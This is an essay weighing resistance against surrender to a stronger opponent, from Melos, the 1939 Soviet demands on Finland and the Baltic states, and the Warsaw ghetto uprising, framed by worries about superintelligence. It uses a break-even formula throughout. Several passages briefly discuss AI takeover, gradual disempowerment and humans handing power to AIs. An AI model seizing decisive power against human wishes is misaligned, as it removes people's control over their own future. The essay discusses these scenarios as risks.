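# Whether to fight or accept defeat when the opponent is stronger, from Melos to artificial intelligence

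## The choice between fighting and yielding

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some of the people doing this work think humans could lose a great deal to such systems, possibly their lives. This raises a question people have faced before with armies and empires, of whether resistance is worth the losses when the other side is stronger and will probably win.

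Some of the warnings come from inside the industry. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports the resignation. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, personally put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang has warned that humans may lose control of self-improving AI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%.

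These numbers are alarming, but someone who gives extinction a 10% chance still expects humanity to survive. The same person might expect to lose their job or any real say in how society runs, so whether they expect defeat depends on which loss is meant.

AI displacement can mean the loss of human work, the loss of human control over society, or human extinction. A person who loses a job to a machine can still vote, and may still have an income if the proceeds are shared. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter*, a 2026 opinion piece against the technology companies, lists shrinking job opportunities alongside data centres' noise and water use as harms the public is expected to tolerate.

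Loss of control is a broader category than extinction. It could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes, or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government without any attack. People might also give control away. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) criticises a scenario called "AI 2040", in which humans willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. People would live on in such a world, perhaps very well, but would not decide anything important. Extinction would leave nobody to be well or badly off.

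The choice also depends on who the opponent is. Companies and governments consist of people, who live under laws, need money and sometimes change their minds. People can oppose them with a lawsuit, a strike or a vote. The US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, whom Common Dreams quotes, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Torres endorses only debate and persuasion. Fighting an AI that already holds power would be very different, and poor odds in that fight are only weak evidence about the odds of stopping people from building the AI.

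Writers also disagree about those second odds. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, lists the precautions that AI researchers urged in 2023, such as slowing development and keeping AI away from outside devices, and says they "will obviously never happen". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders push and that casts them as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Those leaders may gain when people believe in inevitability, even if the belief is correct. Stock has a point about incentives, since AI companies make their money by getting AI into as many processes as possible. But laws can change incentives, and a forecast like Stock's is more likely to come true if it persuades people not to try.

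### Butler's letter of 1863

The fear of losing to machines is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English settler who later developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*. Butler argued that machines had developed faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He applied Darwin's reasoning to them, arguing that people kept and improved useful machines much as natural selection shapes living things. If this continued, he reasoned, people would build their own successors.

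Butler expects humans to lose control but keep their work, as more and more of them spend their lives tending machines. He thinks humans would be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably be better off than in their present "wild state". Machines would have reason to treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and above all make new ones. Butler recognizes that this holds only until machines can reproduce without help, which he thinks people would like nothing better than to see. Stock makes much the same case for AI, arguing that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of such useful servants, but this too holds only while the superintelligence needs people.

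Then Butler abruptly calls for "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection proves the damage is done, and that people already serve the machines and accept it. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he ends by presenting the subject "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society. Even if he was joking, he makes a real argument about timing. The best moment to fight is while the machines still need people, but that is also when they look most useful and least dangerous, so hardly anybody will want to fight them.

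### Melos, 416 BC

Butler was guessing about the future, but the people of Melos, a small island in the Aegean, faced an army that had already arrived. They were descended from Spartan colonists and, unlike the other islanders, had refused to join the Athenian empire. They stayed neutral at first in the war between Athens and Sparta, then turned hostile after the Athenians ravaged their land. In the summer of 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, estimates the island's entire population at perhaps 3,000.

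Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to talk. Thucydides presents the talks as an exchange of arguments in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, a passage from his history of the war. The wording is his own, though Bosworth thinks that a similar dialogue did take place and that people remembered the gist.

The Athenians begin by refusing to discuss justice. They say practical people know that justice depends on equal power to compel, and that otherwise "the strong do what they have the power to do". They then offer to let Melos keep its property if it becomes an ally and pays tribute. The Melians would escape disaster, and Athens would profit from leaving the city intact. The Melians ask whether they could be neutral friends instead. The Athenians refuse because their subjects would take friendship with an independent island as a sign of weakness.

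The Melians return to justice by appealing to Athenian self-interest. They argue that fair dealing protects anyone in danger, and that Athens may need it when its own empire falls. The Athenians say they will take that risk. The Melians then say that free people would be cowards to submit without trying everything. The Athenians answer that this is not a fair fight, with honour on one side and shame on the other, and that the Melians should think about staying alive.

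Next the Melians appeal to hope. They argue that luck in war sometimes makes up for smaller numbers, while surrender would end all hope at once. The Athenians reply that hope is dangerous for people who stake everything on it, because they recognise the danger only when it is too late. Finally the Melians count on the gods, who they say favour the just, and on Sparta, which cannot abandon its own colonists without losing its friends' trust. The Athenians think that gods and men alike rule wherever they can, and that the Spartans dislike danger and are unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controls the sea.

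The Melians refused, citing 700 years of liberty, and again proposed neutrality. The Athenians built a wall around the city and blockaded it. The defenders twice captured part of the siege lines, and brought in food the first time, but no Spartan help came. That winter, after more Athenian troops arrived and there was some treachery inside the city, Melos surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 colonists to settle the island. Both sides would have done better with a deal, and the bargaining model of war starts from the puzzle of why sides fight in such cases.

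Bosworth argues that Melos should have yielded at once, and that Thucydides thought so too. The "slavery" the Melians feared was a metaphor, since a tributary city kept its land and institutions, while resistance brought literal slavery. A recent precedent was Scione, a city that deserted Athens in 423 BC with the encouragement of the Spartan general Brasidas. Sparta left it with a small garrison and then gave it up in a peace treaty, and the Athenians killed its men and enslaved the rest. Carystus, another small city, resisted the Persians in 490 BC but yielded once they had ravaged its land, so it survived and later capitulated to Athens.

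On Bosworth's reading, appeals to justice could not have worked, because the Athenian assembly had already voted for the expedition and the generals could not abandon it just because the Melians had the better argument. All this is a strong case about what the Melians should have expected, but it does not settle how much independence was worth to them.

### The break-even chance

*The Melian Dilemma* (Dal Borgo, 2019) observes that Thucydides' characters seem to weigh possible actions and the payoff of each outcome, as players do in game theory. This comparison can be written in one line. Let F be the value of winning freedom, S the value of submission, D the value of defeat after fighting, and p the chance of winning. Let h be any value resistance has in itself, and t its effect, good or bad, on other people and later conflicts.

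Yielding is worth S. Fighting brings F with probability p and D with probability 1 − p, plus h and t either way. So fighting is at least as good as yielding when

pF + (1 − p)D + h + t ≥ S

Gathering the terms in p, and dividing by F − D (which is positive so long as winning beats losing), gives

p ≥ (S − D − h − t) / (F − D)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance, the probability of winning above which fighting is better than yielding.

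In this example, freedom is worth 100, defeat is worth 0, and h and t are zero. If submission means a tolerable life with a foreign tax to pay, and is worth 60, the break-even chance of winning is 60%. If submission is worth 5, the break-even chance is 5%. If submission is no better than defeat (S = D), the break-even chance is zero, so any chance of winning is enough to justify fighting.

Two people can therefore agree about the odds and still disagree about whether to fight. Much of what the Athenians say at Melos concerns p. But the Melians had called submission slavery from the start, which puts S close to the bottom of the scale, and someone who believes that will fight even when the odds are long. Bosworth's account of submission suggests an S of around 60, and the Melians' chance of winning was far below 60%.

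It is doubtful that Melos had even a 5% chance. *The Melian Dilemma* (Morley, 2019), to which Dal Borgo was responding, describes a computer game that lets players take the Melian side. Morley gives the Spartans a small chance of coming to the rescue, but only after the player has made several attempts. In an informal Twitter poll, 60% of respondents agreed with Thucydides in ruling out a rescue.

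Eleven years later the Athenians were the weaker side. Xenophon's *Hellenica* describes the night in 405 BC when news of a naval disaster reached Athens. Nobody slept, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Spartan forces closed in by land and sea, and the Athenians had no ships, allies or provisions. Even as people starved, they sent no envoys to ask for peace until the food was gone. They had told the Melians that resistance like this was folly, but they believed that surrender meant massacre, so S was no higher than D and they had little to lose by holding out.

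During the same campaign, the Spartan commander Lysander gathered as many Melians as he could and gave them back their island. He did the same for the people of Aegina and for others who had lost their homes, so it would be a mistake to count the Melians' return as a reward for resisting.

The last two terms can matter a good deal, though. In the 60% case, an h of 10 alone lowers the break-even chance to 50%, while a t of −20 alone, perhaps because the conqueror will punish the neighbours as well, raises it to 80%. If h and t together are greater than S − D, the threshold falls below zero, and fighting is worthwhile even with no chance of winning. This conflicts with the success condition in just-war theory, which permits force only when it has a reasonable prospect of achieving its aim.

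For AI, S depends heavily on which loss people face. Life without a job might score 60 or better for somebody with a secure income. Life under AI rule could be like that of Butler's contented horse, or far worse. If the AI is going to kill everyone whether or not they yield, S equals D and people gain nothing by yielding.

The value of fighting and losing, D, depends on the opponent. People who campaign against an AI company and fail usually lose little more than time and money. If winning is worth F = 100, submitting S = 60 and losing D = 58, the break-even chance of winning is 2/42, a little under 5%. People who rise against an AI already in power and fail could lose everything that submission would have left them. D would then be 0, which raises the break-even chance to 60%.

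### Where the formula runs out

Nobody at Melos knew p, and the Athenians, who were most confident about it, were the ones demanding surrender. Emotion also affects estimates of p. In *Project Fear*, Serafim (2026) uses prospect theory, the psychology of how people weigh risky gains and losses, to explain why the Athenian threats failed. Serafim argues that once people see their position as one of massive loss, hope and anger magnify a faint possibility until it looks like a workable plan, and more threats do not help. Morley saw something similar when a group in Devon played through the dialogue as a game. The "Melians" began calm and grew more belligerent as they felt trapped, but a single session is only weak evidence. A desperate choice also does not show that anyone misjudged the odds, because when S is near D, even a small p, accurately judged, is enough reason to fight. To tell whether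 the Melians misjudged p or had little to lose, we would have to know how they really valued submission.

Some people would also refuse to give h a number, because doing so implies that some amount of honour is worth some number of lives. When the Melians say that submitting would be cowardly, they may mean that honour counts for a lot, or that free people must never surrender, whatever the consequences. The formula gives no answer for someone who holds the second view.

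The Greeks did not agree on the matter either. Bosworth documents a long tradition, going back to the poet Hesiod, that whoever fights a stronger opponent suffers both pain and shame. The historian Polybius condemned the Greek rebels of 147–146 BC for their folly, but he admired the desperate resistance of Abydus against Philip V of Macedon. Bosworth calls him inconsistent, though many readers will sympathise with both judgements.

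The formula also has a single S, as if the same person made the choice and bore the consequences. At Melos the leaders kept the Athenian envoys away from the people, and the envoys said this was to stop the people being persuaded. Bosworth points out that the ruling few stood to lose their independence under Athens, while many ordinary Melians might have accepted tribute. The treachery at the end of the siege fits this reading, though Bosworth grants that it does not prove it. So S may have been low for those who decided and much higher for those who were sold into slavery. In Morley's game, the leaders and the people can meet different fates.

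With AI, the few might just as easily yield on behalf of the many. Torres objects that a voluntary handover would let a tiny group with disproportionate influence decide the future of some 8.3 billion people, and adds that approximately all of those people are against it. The second claim is rhetoric, since the 8.3 billion include the people who want the handover, but no one has held a vote on it.

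## Finland and the Baltic states, 1939-1940

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union made similar demands on four small neighbours within a few weeks of each other. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in, while Finland refused. These cases allow a better comparison of yielding and resisting than Melos does, because nobody can know how Melos would have fared if it had yielded. In August, Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that put Estonia, Latvia and Finland in the Soviet sphere of interest. The two powers added Lithuania in September.

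### Why the Baltic governments yielded

The Soviet Union approached Estonia first. Viise's *The Soviet Occupation of Estonia 1939-1940* describes how the foreign minister, Karl Selter, travelled to Moscow in late September to sign a trade agreement. During a wait of a couple of hours at a Soviet border town, he saw troops in full combat gear heading for the frontier. In the Kremlin, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked for military bases in Estonia for as long as the war in Europe lasted. Molotov promised that Estonia would keep its independence, parliament, army and economic system, and warned Selter not to make the Soviet Union use force.

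The Estonians looked for help and found none. Finland did not want to get involved, Latvia feared antagonising Moscow, and neither knew that the secret protocol covered them too. Britain and France were preoccupied with Germany, and the German ambassador advised Estonia to accept. The Soviet troops already at the border outnumbered Estonia's forces by ten to one, and their advantage in tanks, aircraft and artillery was even larger. President Konstantin Päts could mobilise 90,000 men but did not expect to hold out for more than three weeks. He thought the physical survival of the people mattered most, and nearly all the cabinet and a majority in parliament supported him.

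Estonia signed on 28 September, agreeing to admit 25,000 Soviet soldiers. Latvia followed on 5 October and Lithuania on 10 October. Viise cites an Estonian journalist who reported enormous relief among the population when the news came out.

Baltic leaders were also trying to gain time. *The Loss of the Baltics' Independence* (2018), an article from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that all three governments were counting on Germany to win in western Europe and then crush the Soviet Union, and were willing to give up some independence until that happened. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, but by then the three states had ceased to function, and the Germans occupied them instead of restoring them.

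For some months the agreement seemed to work. According to Viise, the Red Army generally kept to its terms in Estonia and stayed out of the country's internal affairs. The Estonian commander-in-chief, Johan Laidoner, returned from visiting Stalin in December confident that Moscow would respect Estonian independence. But in June 1940, as France collapsed, Moscow demanded that all three countries form new governments and admit more troops. It annexed them barely seven weeks later, according to Eurozine's *Baltic battleground*. The Soviet authorities deported Päts, who died in their custody in 1956.

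### Why Finland refused

According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Stalin wanted Finland to give him a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian Isthmus near Leningrad, and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. He said he worried that Germany might attack Leningrad through Finland. The Finns made counteroffers, but Stalin conceded little.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses the case to explain how two sides can end up in a war that neither wants. Some concessions make the side that grants them easier to defeat later. Even if both sides would prefer a limited deal to a war, the stronger one cannot prove that it will not use its new position to demand more. Fearon says the Finns were reluctant to give up even tiny islands because they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and cites what Stalin had just done in the Baltic states. By November 1939, though,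 Stalin had only forced those states to sign agreements and accept Soviet bases. He annexed them after Finland's war had ended, so the Finns were acting on a suspicion.

The Finns also doubted that refusing the Soviet demands would mean war. In Moore's interview *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, Rentola, a Finnish historian of the period, says they did not expect the Soviets to attack in midwinter or without an ultimatum. Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, used records of international disputes and crises to test why weak states refuse demands from much stronger ones. They found that it matters whether the threat is credible and how much the weaker state cares about its sovereignty and territory. Both factors fit Finland, which is therefore a poor example of people knowingly choosing a hopeless fight, since the Finns refused partly because they doubted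 that war would follow.

The Red Army attacked on 30 November, and Moscow set up a puppet Finnish government. It expected a quick victory, but Finnish troops held on for over three months. In the northern forests, they split up Soviet columns on narrow roads and destroyed them. Stalin then dropped the puppet government and made peace with the real one in March 1940. Rentola attributes the decision to make peace partly to British and French plans to help Finland and bomb the Soviet oil centres on the Caspian Sea.

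### The costs of each choice

| | Finland | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in resisting, 1939–40 | About 26,000 soldiers dead or missing | Almost none |
| People forced to move | About 410,000 evacuees, 12% of the population | Roughly 40,000 deportees in June 1941 and over 90,000 in March 1949 |
| Territory | Lost the Karelian Isthmus, Ladoga Karelia, Salla and several islands, and leased out Hanko | Lost all of it |
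| Independence | Kept | Lost until 1991 |

Päts's decision seemed better than Finland's until the summer of 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia. That spring, Estonia had avoided war and still had its own government, while Finland had lost thousands of men and, as Sechser notes, more land than Stalin had originally demanded.

The full death tolls are harder to compare. Rentola says Finland lost almost 100,000 soldiers between 1939 and 1945 but only about 2,000 civilians, because no foreign army ever overran the country. The Baltic states went through a Soviet occupation, a German one and then another Soviet one. During the German occupation, Germans and local collaborators murdered roughly a quarter of a million Jews. Not all these deaths can be blamed on the decisions of 1939, since a three-week war with the Soviet Union would not have kept the Germans out in 1941.

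### What submission was expected to bring

The break-even formula shows why trust in Moscow mattered so much. Suppose that an agreement Moscow keeps is worth 80, an agreement followed by annexation is worth 10, and fighting and losing is worth 0. Keeping independence through a war as costly as Finland's is worth 70. If q is the chance that Moscow keeps its word, the value of submission is

S = 80q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 70q

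Leaving out any value that resistance has in itself (h) and its effects on others (t), the break-even chance is

S / 70 = q + 1/7

Someone who is certain that Moscow will break its word should fight if fighting has at least a 14% chance of preserving independence. Someone who thinks Moscow is as likely as not to keep its word should fight only if that chance is at least 64%. If q, the probability that Moscow keeps its word, is above 6/7, fighting never makes sense, because yielding is worth more than even a successful war.

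These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the Finnish decision depended heavily on q and the Estonian one did not. Even if Päts had foreseen the annexation, he would have needed about a one-in-seven chance of successful resistance to justify fighting, and a country that expected to last three weeks without allies had a far smaller chance than that. To choose war anyway, he would have had to believe that losing one was no worse than being annexed without one, or that resistance was worth a lot for other reasons.

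Finland could have been one of those reasons. Viise notes that the Soviets used their Estonian air bases to attack Finnish cities, so Estonia's acceptance made things worse for Finland. Finland's resistance helped the Baltic states a little, because Moscow delayed its plans for them until the fighting in Finland was over.

Yielding also took away the chance to fight later. According to ICDS, the Baltic states could have fought a short war in 1939, but by June 1940, with Soviet bases on their soil and more troops arriving, large-scale armed resistance was hopeless. Fearon describes this danger in a model where a state that expects to become much weaker may be right to fight at once, even if it knows exactly how strong the other side is. For Estonia, though, the chance lost by yielding was very small.

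### How fair the comparison is

By numbers alone, the three Baltic states together were stronger than Finland. ICDS estimates that they could have mobilised some 570,000 men, about twice as many as Finland had at the start of the Winter War. They had about 900 artillery pieces to Finland's 418, and more than 400 aircraft to its 114. But by one estimate they had weapons for only 340,000 of those men. Finland's eastern border was also much easier to defend, and Finland could get supplies through Scandinavia, while the Baltic states had no such route after Poland fell.

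The Baltic states had also never agreed on which country was the greatest threat. For years Lithuania's main quarrels were with Poland and Germany, and it looked to Moscow for support. Latvia's generals worried most about Germany, while its diplomats worried about the Soviet Union. When the Soviet demands came, each government negotiated alone. Estonia had not partly mobilised when war broke out in Europe because it wanted to look neutral, and Viise reports that contradictory orders confused some of its units when the army went on alert. Finland had weeks to call up its reserves while talks went on.

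ICDS rejects the idea that the Baltic position was totally hopeless and points to options between war and quiet acceptance. The three governments could have negotiated together, protested to the League of Nations, or prepared governments in exile. Instead they told the world that they had signed the agreements freely. A protest would not have stopped the Red Army, and the League's support for Finland was mostly symbolic, although it did expel the Soviet Union. But protest would have led to far fewer deaths than war, so the aim of saving lives does not justify calling the agreements voluntary. The governments kept silent because open distrust might have provoked Moscow and Berlin, but that made sense only as long as patience could save them.

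Finland's survival also owed a lot to events after the Winter War. Rentola says the Soviets planned a new attack in 1940, and that Stalin dropped it when Hitler made clear he did not want another war in the Baltic region. In June 1941, Finland joined Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union to get its land back. It lost that war too, with over 60,000 more dead or missing, and made peace in September 1944. By then the Allies had landed in Normandy and Stalin needed his troops for the race to Berlin. According to History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review*, Rentola credits Finnish political skill, but also "timing and a dose of fool's luck". Finland could have fought just as well in 1939 and still been occupied.

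The Winter War may have helped Finland in these later crises by giving it a reputation for toughness. In the model in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), a weak state can gain by refusing a demand it would rather accept, because the stronger state then thinks it is tough and demands less next time. Sechser uses this concern for reputation to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. Rentola says that Soviet leaders learned to respect the Finns for their fighting, but it is hard to separate that respect from Stalin's other reasons for holding back, such as Hitler's objections in 1940.

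Stalin's aims are also disputed. In his account of the talks, Sechser describes Stalin as wanting a buffer for Leningrad and hoping to avoid war, and concludes that each side overestimated its bargaining strength. If so, Finland might have kept its independence by giving up some islands and a base. But in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, which compares the Winter War with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Sechser (2022) says that Stalin invaded partly to install a puppet regime. The government that Moscow set up for Finland supports this, as does Rentola's report that Stalin spoke in January 1940 of the need to kill Finnish officers.

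That is strong evidence of what defeat would have meant, but weaker evidence of what would have followed a deal, since Stalin's aims could have grown once he was at war. The Baltic annexations are better evidence on the second question, because those governments had made a deal and received explicit promises. They make a low q more reasonable than a high one, although Stalin may not have decided on annexation until Germany defeated France.

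### How often the weaker side wins

A small state cannot learn much about its own chances from a single war. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) therefore examines wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents. It measures each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's result because great powers have commitments elsewhere. It includes the war if that side still has at least a five-to-one advantage.

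Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, the 2005 book that followed the article, counts 200 such wars and finds that the weaker side won 28.5% of them. Its share rose over time:

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one aims to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when one was direct and the other indirect. Wars with opposing approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, which gave the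 stronger side's public or elites more time to turn against the war.

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, a population willing to help, and an enemy with some restraint. Baltic partisans fought from the forests after the Soviets returned in 1944, but the Soviets deported families who might have supported them, and the partisans lost.

The figures are less reliable than they look. The measure multiplies population by number of soldiers, so a country with only 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers of its opponent has a ten-to-one advantage before the halving. The measure also leaves out training and equipment, so Israel counts as the weaker side in the Six-Day War of 1967, which it won. The article codes stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes the Korean War a success for the weaker one. Yet it codes the Winter War simply as a Soviet win, even though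 Finland kept its independence.

The 63% figure rests on very few cases. Only 22 wars in the article's list have opposite approaches, and the weaker side is listed as the winner in 14. Some of the coding is also doubtful. Vietnam is described in the text as a war of opposite approaches but listed under the same approach. States also don't pick strategies at random. Those that choose guerrilla warfare often have mountains, forests or friendly neighbours, which would help them whatever strategy they used.

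An even bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to fight is that the data include only wars averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. They include Finland in 1939 but omit Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania because those countries yielded.

Suppose a great power threatens 100 small states, of which 80 have a 5% chance of winning a war against it and 20 have a 50% chance. If all of them fought, 14 would win. If the 80 weakest give in and only the other 20 fight, ten win, and a historian who counts wars finds that the weaker side wins half the time. Any of the 80 that took this as its own chance of winning would overestimate it tenfold.

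Selection can also lower the figure. People who expect to die whether or not they yield may fight even with almost no chance of winning, which adds defeats to the record. Sechser argues that a strong state demands less when it expects a tough opponent, so some of the weak states best able to resist receive demands they can accept and never have to fight. Leaving out the Baltic states makes the odds look better than they were, but nobody knows how much these other effects offset that.

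## The Warsaw ghetto uprising

The Jews who took up arms in the Warsaw ghetto in April 1943 expected to die whether or not they fought. Unlike the Baltic governments, which in 1939 could still hope that Moscow would keep its word, they had already seen the Germans break their promises.

The Germans had sealed the ghetto in November 1940 with about 400,000 people inside, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*. In the summer of 1942 they deported about 265,000 of them to the killing centre at Treblinka. After reports of the murders reached Warsaw, a group of mostly young survivors founded the Jewish Fighting Organisation (ŻOB, from its Polish initials), the museum also records. When the Germans came to deport more people in January 1943, ŻOB opened fire. The Germans executed 1,000 Jews in retaliation, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Warsaw Ghetto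 Uprising*.

ŻOB had very few weapons. On 13 March 1943 its commander, the 23-year-old Mordechai Anielewicz, wrote to the Polish underground to ask for more (Yad Vashem, *Appeal of the Jewish Fighting Organization to the Polish Underground*, 1943). He said the Jews of Warsaw would probably die within days. Of the 49 weapons ŻOB had received, only 36 were usable, with at most ten bullets each.

According to Żbikowski in *The 83rd anniversary of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, ŻOB had about 250 fighters by April, armed with pistols, petrol bombs and three rifles. The Jewish Military Union (ŻZW), a separate right-wing group, had about as many fighters and better arms, including at least one machine gun. Perhaps 300 armed civilians joined them.

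The fighters had no escape plan. Yitzhak Zuckerman, ŻOB's representative outside the ghetto, said after the war that they had prepared no bases there because they did not think anyone would survive (Lehnstaedt, 2025, *The Forgotten Resistance*). They regarded even the thought of escape as weakness. Marek Edelman, another ŻOB commander, remembered Anielewicz shouting that they would die for honour and for history. Edelman also suspected that Anielewicz had privately kept a childlike hope of some kind of victory.

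### The fighting and its costs

On 19 April about 850 soldiers marched into the ghetto. Fighters attacked them from the buildings with grenades and petrol bombs, set a tank on fire and forced them to withdraw. Jürgen Stroop, an SS general, took command that day and sent the troops back in. At Muranowski Square, the ŻZW held out for almost four days beneath a Polish flag and a Jewish one. A surviving fighter recalled that they had made the flags from a blanket and a broom.

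On 22 April Stroop began burning the ghetto street by street to force people out of hiding. The next day Anielewicz wrote to Zuckerman that the Germans had twice run away and that the dream of his life had come true. In *The Last Letter From Ghetto Revolt Commander Mordecai Anielewicz, Warsaw* (1943), he also says that nearly everyone still in the ghetto will die sooner or later. A radio report about the fighting had encouraged him, because it meant that people outside the ghetto remembered those inside. Anielewicz died when the Germans attacked his bunker on 8 May. Many of his comrades also died, a large number of them by suicide. Two days later 30 to 40 fighters escaped through the sewers.

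Most of those who resisted had no weapons. Tens of thousands of people hid in cellars and bunkers, and Lehnstaedt argues that the uprising lasted more than three weeks because they refused to come out. German factory owners had offered the ghetto's workers transfers to labour camps near Lublin. At one workshop with almost 4,000 workers, only 28 answered the first call. Żbikowski estimates that 12,000 of the ghetto's roughly 30,000 workers eventually left their hiding places voluntarily, after further promises and threats.

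At least 7,000 Jews died in the ghetto, and the Germans sent about 7,000 more to their deaths at Treblinka. They deported another 42,000 to Majdanek and to labour camps, and shot most of them over two days that November. Most of the workers who had trusted the offer therefore gained only about six months. The writer Anka Grupińska has identified 275 ŻOB fighters, of whom 31 survived the war.

German losses are disputed. Stroop reported 16 dead and 85 wounded, while the Polish Home Army estimated 86 dead and 420 wounded. Lehnstaedt suggests that Stroop left out his non-German auxiliaries, but Żbikowski's breakdown of the 16 includes two Ukrainian guards and a Polish policeman. Even the higher estimate is a small fraction of the number of Jews who died.

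### Why resistance came in Warsaw

In *Hope and Honor* (2022), the sociologist Rachel Einwohner asks why any Jews in the ghettos fought, rather than the more common question of why more did not. She compared Warsaw, Vilna (now Vilnius) and Łódź, drawing on existing histories and about 120 video testimonies from survivors. According to a review by Ozacky Stern (2024), Einwohner concludes that threat matters more than opportunity in getting people to act together. The Warsaw fighters had hardly any resources and no prospect of winning. They fought once they had concluded that the Germans would kill them anyway, and they thought it more honourable to die in battle than to submit.

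In the break-even formula, submission had become worth no more than defeat, so any value people saw in resistance itself could be enough to make fighting the better choice. The historian Israel Gutman took a similar view, calling hopelessness "a prerequisite for resistance" in a remark quoted by Israel National News' *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*.

It was not enough by itself. The same article counts about 5,000 Jewish fighters in the part of Poland that included Warsaw, where about 1.5 million Jews had lived in 1939. Many of the rest died before they could have fought, and others had no weapons or had children to look after. Ozacky Stern notes that armed resistance appealed mainly to young people without families.

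Einwohner's explanation also fits the fighters better than the much larger number who hid. Żbikowski says that people built hiding places because they hoped to survive in them. They had stopped trusting German promises, though, and had direct evidence that obedience would not save them, since a work certificate no longer protected anyone from being shot in the street.

The fighters' certainty that they would die may also have made their deaths more likely. Because they had arranged no way out, their comrades had to improvise one in May, when the ghetto was burning and the Germans were blocking the sewers. Some of those who died might have lived if the fighters had been hopeful enough in March to plan an escape.

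### Łódź and Vilna

In Łódź, Chaim Rumkowski, the head of the Jewish council, believed that the Germans would spare people whose labour they needed, so he turned the ghetto into a supplier of goods for the German army. He also helped the Germans deport people who could not work, including young children. The ghetto was cut off from the country around it, and Ozacky Stern writes that people there resisted Rumkowski more than they resisted the Germans.

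Rumkowski's policy failed, but it did delay the ghetto's destruction. The Łódź ghetto outlasted Warsaw's by more than a year, until the Germans sent most of the remaining people to Auschwitz in August 1944. Soviet troops had already reached the Vistula, and they took Łódź the following January. If they had arrived that summer, tens of thousands of people might have lived. The case for survival through labour would then look much stronger today, although the policy would still have depended on handing over the people who could not work.

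Vilna had an armed underground, the United Partisan Organisation (FPO), whose members could join Soviet partisans in the nearby forests. The head of the ghetto, Jacob Gens, told people they would survive if they worked and obeyed. On 8 July 1943, Tablet recounts, the German security policeman Bruno Kittel demanded that Gens hand over the FPO's commander, Itzik Wittenberg. A prisoner had named him under interrogation.

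Police arrested Wittenberg, and FPO fighters freed him. According to Yad Vashem, the Germans then threatened to destroy the ghetto unless they got him, and Gens appealed to the residents, many of whom turned against the underground. The FPO's leaders also doubted that the time was right for an uprising. Wittenberg gave himself up on 16 July and took poison in prison.

The residents knew about the killings at Ponary, outside Vilna. Earlier that year the Germans had murdered about 3,800 people there from the region's smaller ghettos, and Yad Vashem reports that the news spread fear and despair through the ghetto. Many residents still thought that workers might be spared. Giving up one man offered some chance that the rest would live, while an uprising seemed certain to get them killed.

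Yad Vashem's *The Wittenberg Affair* opens with a passage from the Jerusalem Talmud on this choice. If attackers demand that a group hand over any one person, the group must refuse, even if everyone will die. If the attackers name the person, the group should hand him over. The rule does not depend only on the number of lives saved, which is the same in both cases. One possible reason for the difference is that the group does not have to choose who will die when the attackers name someone.

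Kittel supervised the destruction of the ghetto two months later. Wittenberg's death had gained the residents those two months, though an uprising in July would probably not have saved them either. Some young people used the time to escape to the forests, but this endangered others. The Holocaust Chronicle records that after nine partisans from Vilna died in an ambush in late July, the Gestapo executed 32 of their relatives. Kittel announced that he would kill the whole family of anyone who escaped to the forest.

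### The success condition

Few people today would condemn the Warsaw fighters. It is surprisingly hard to explain why they were justified, though, because a common view of self-defence leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. What justifies killing an attacker is the protection it gives to the victims.
2. The Warsaw fighters did not expect to protect anyone.
3. So they were not justified in killing German soldiers.

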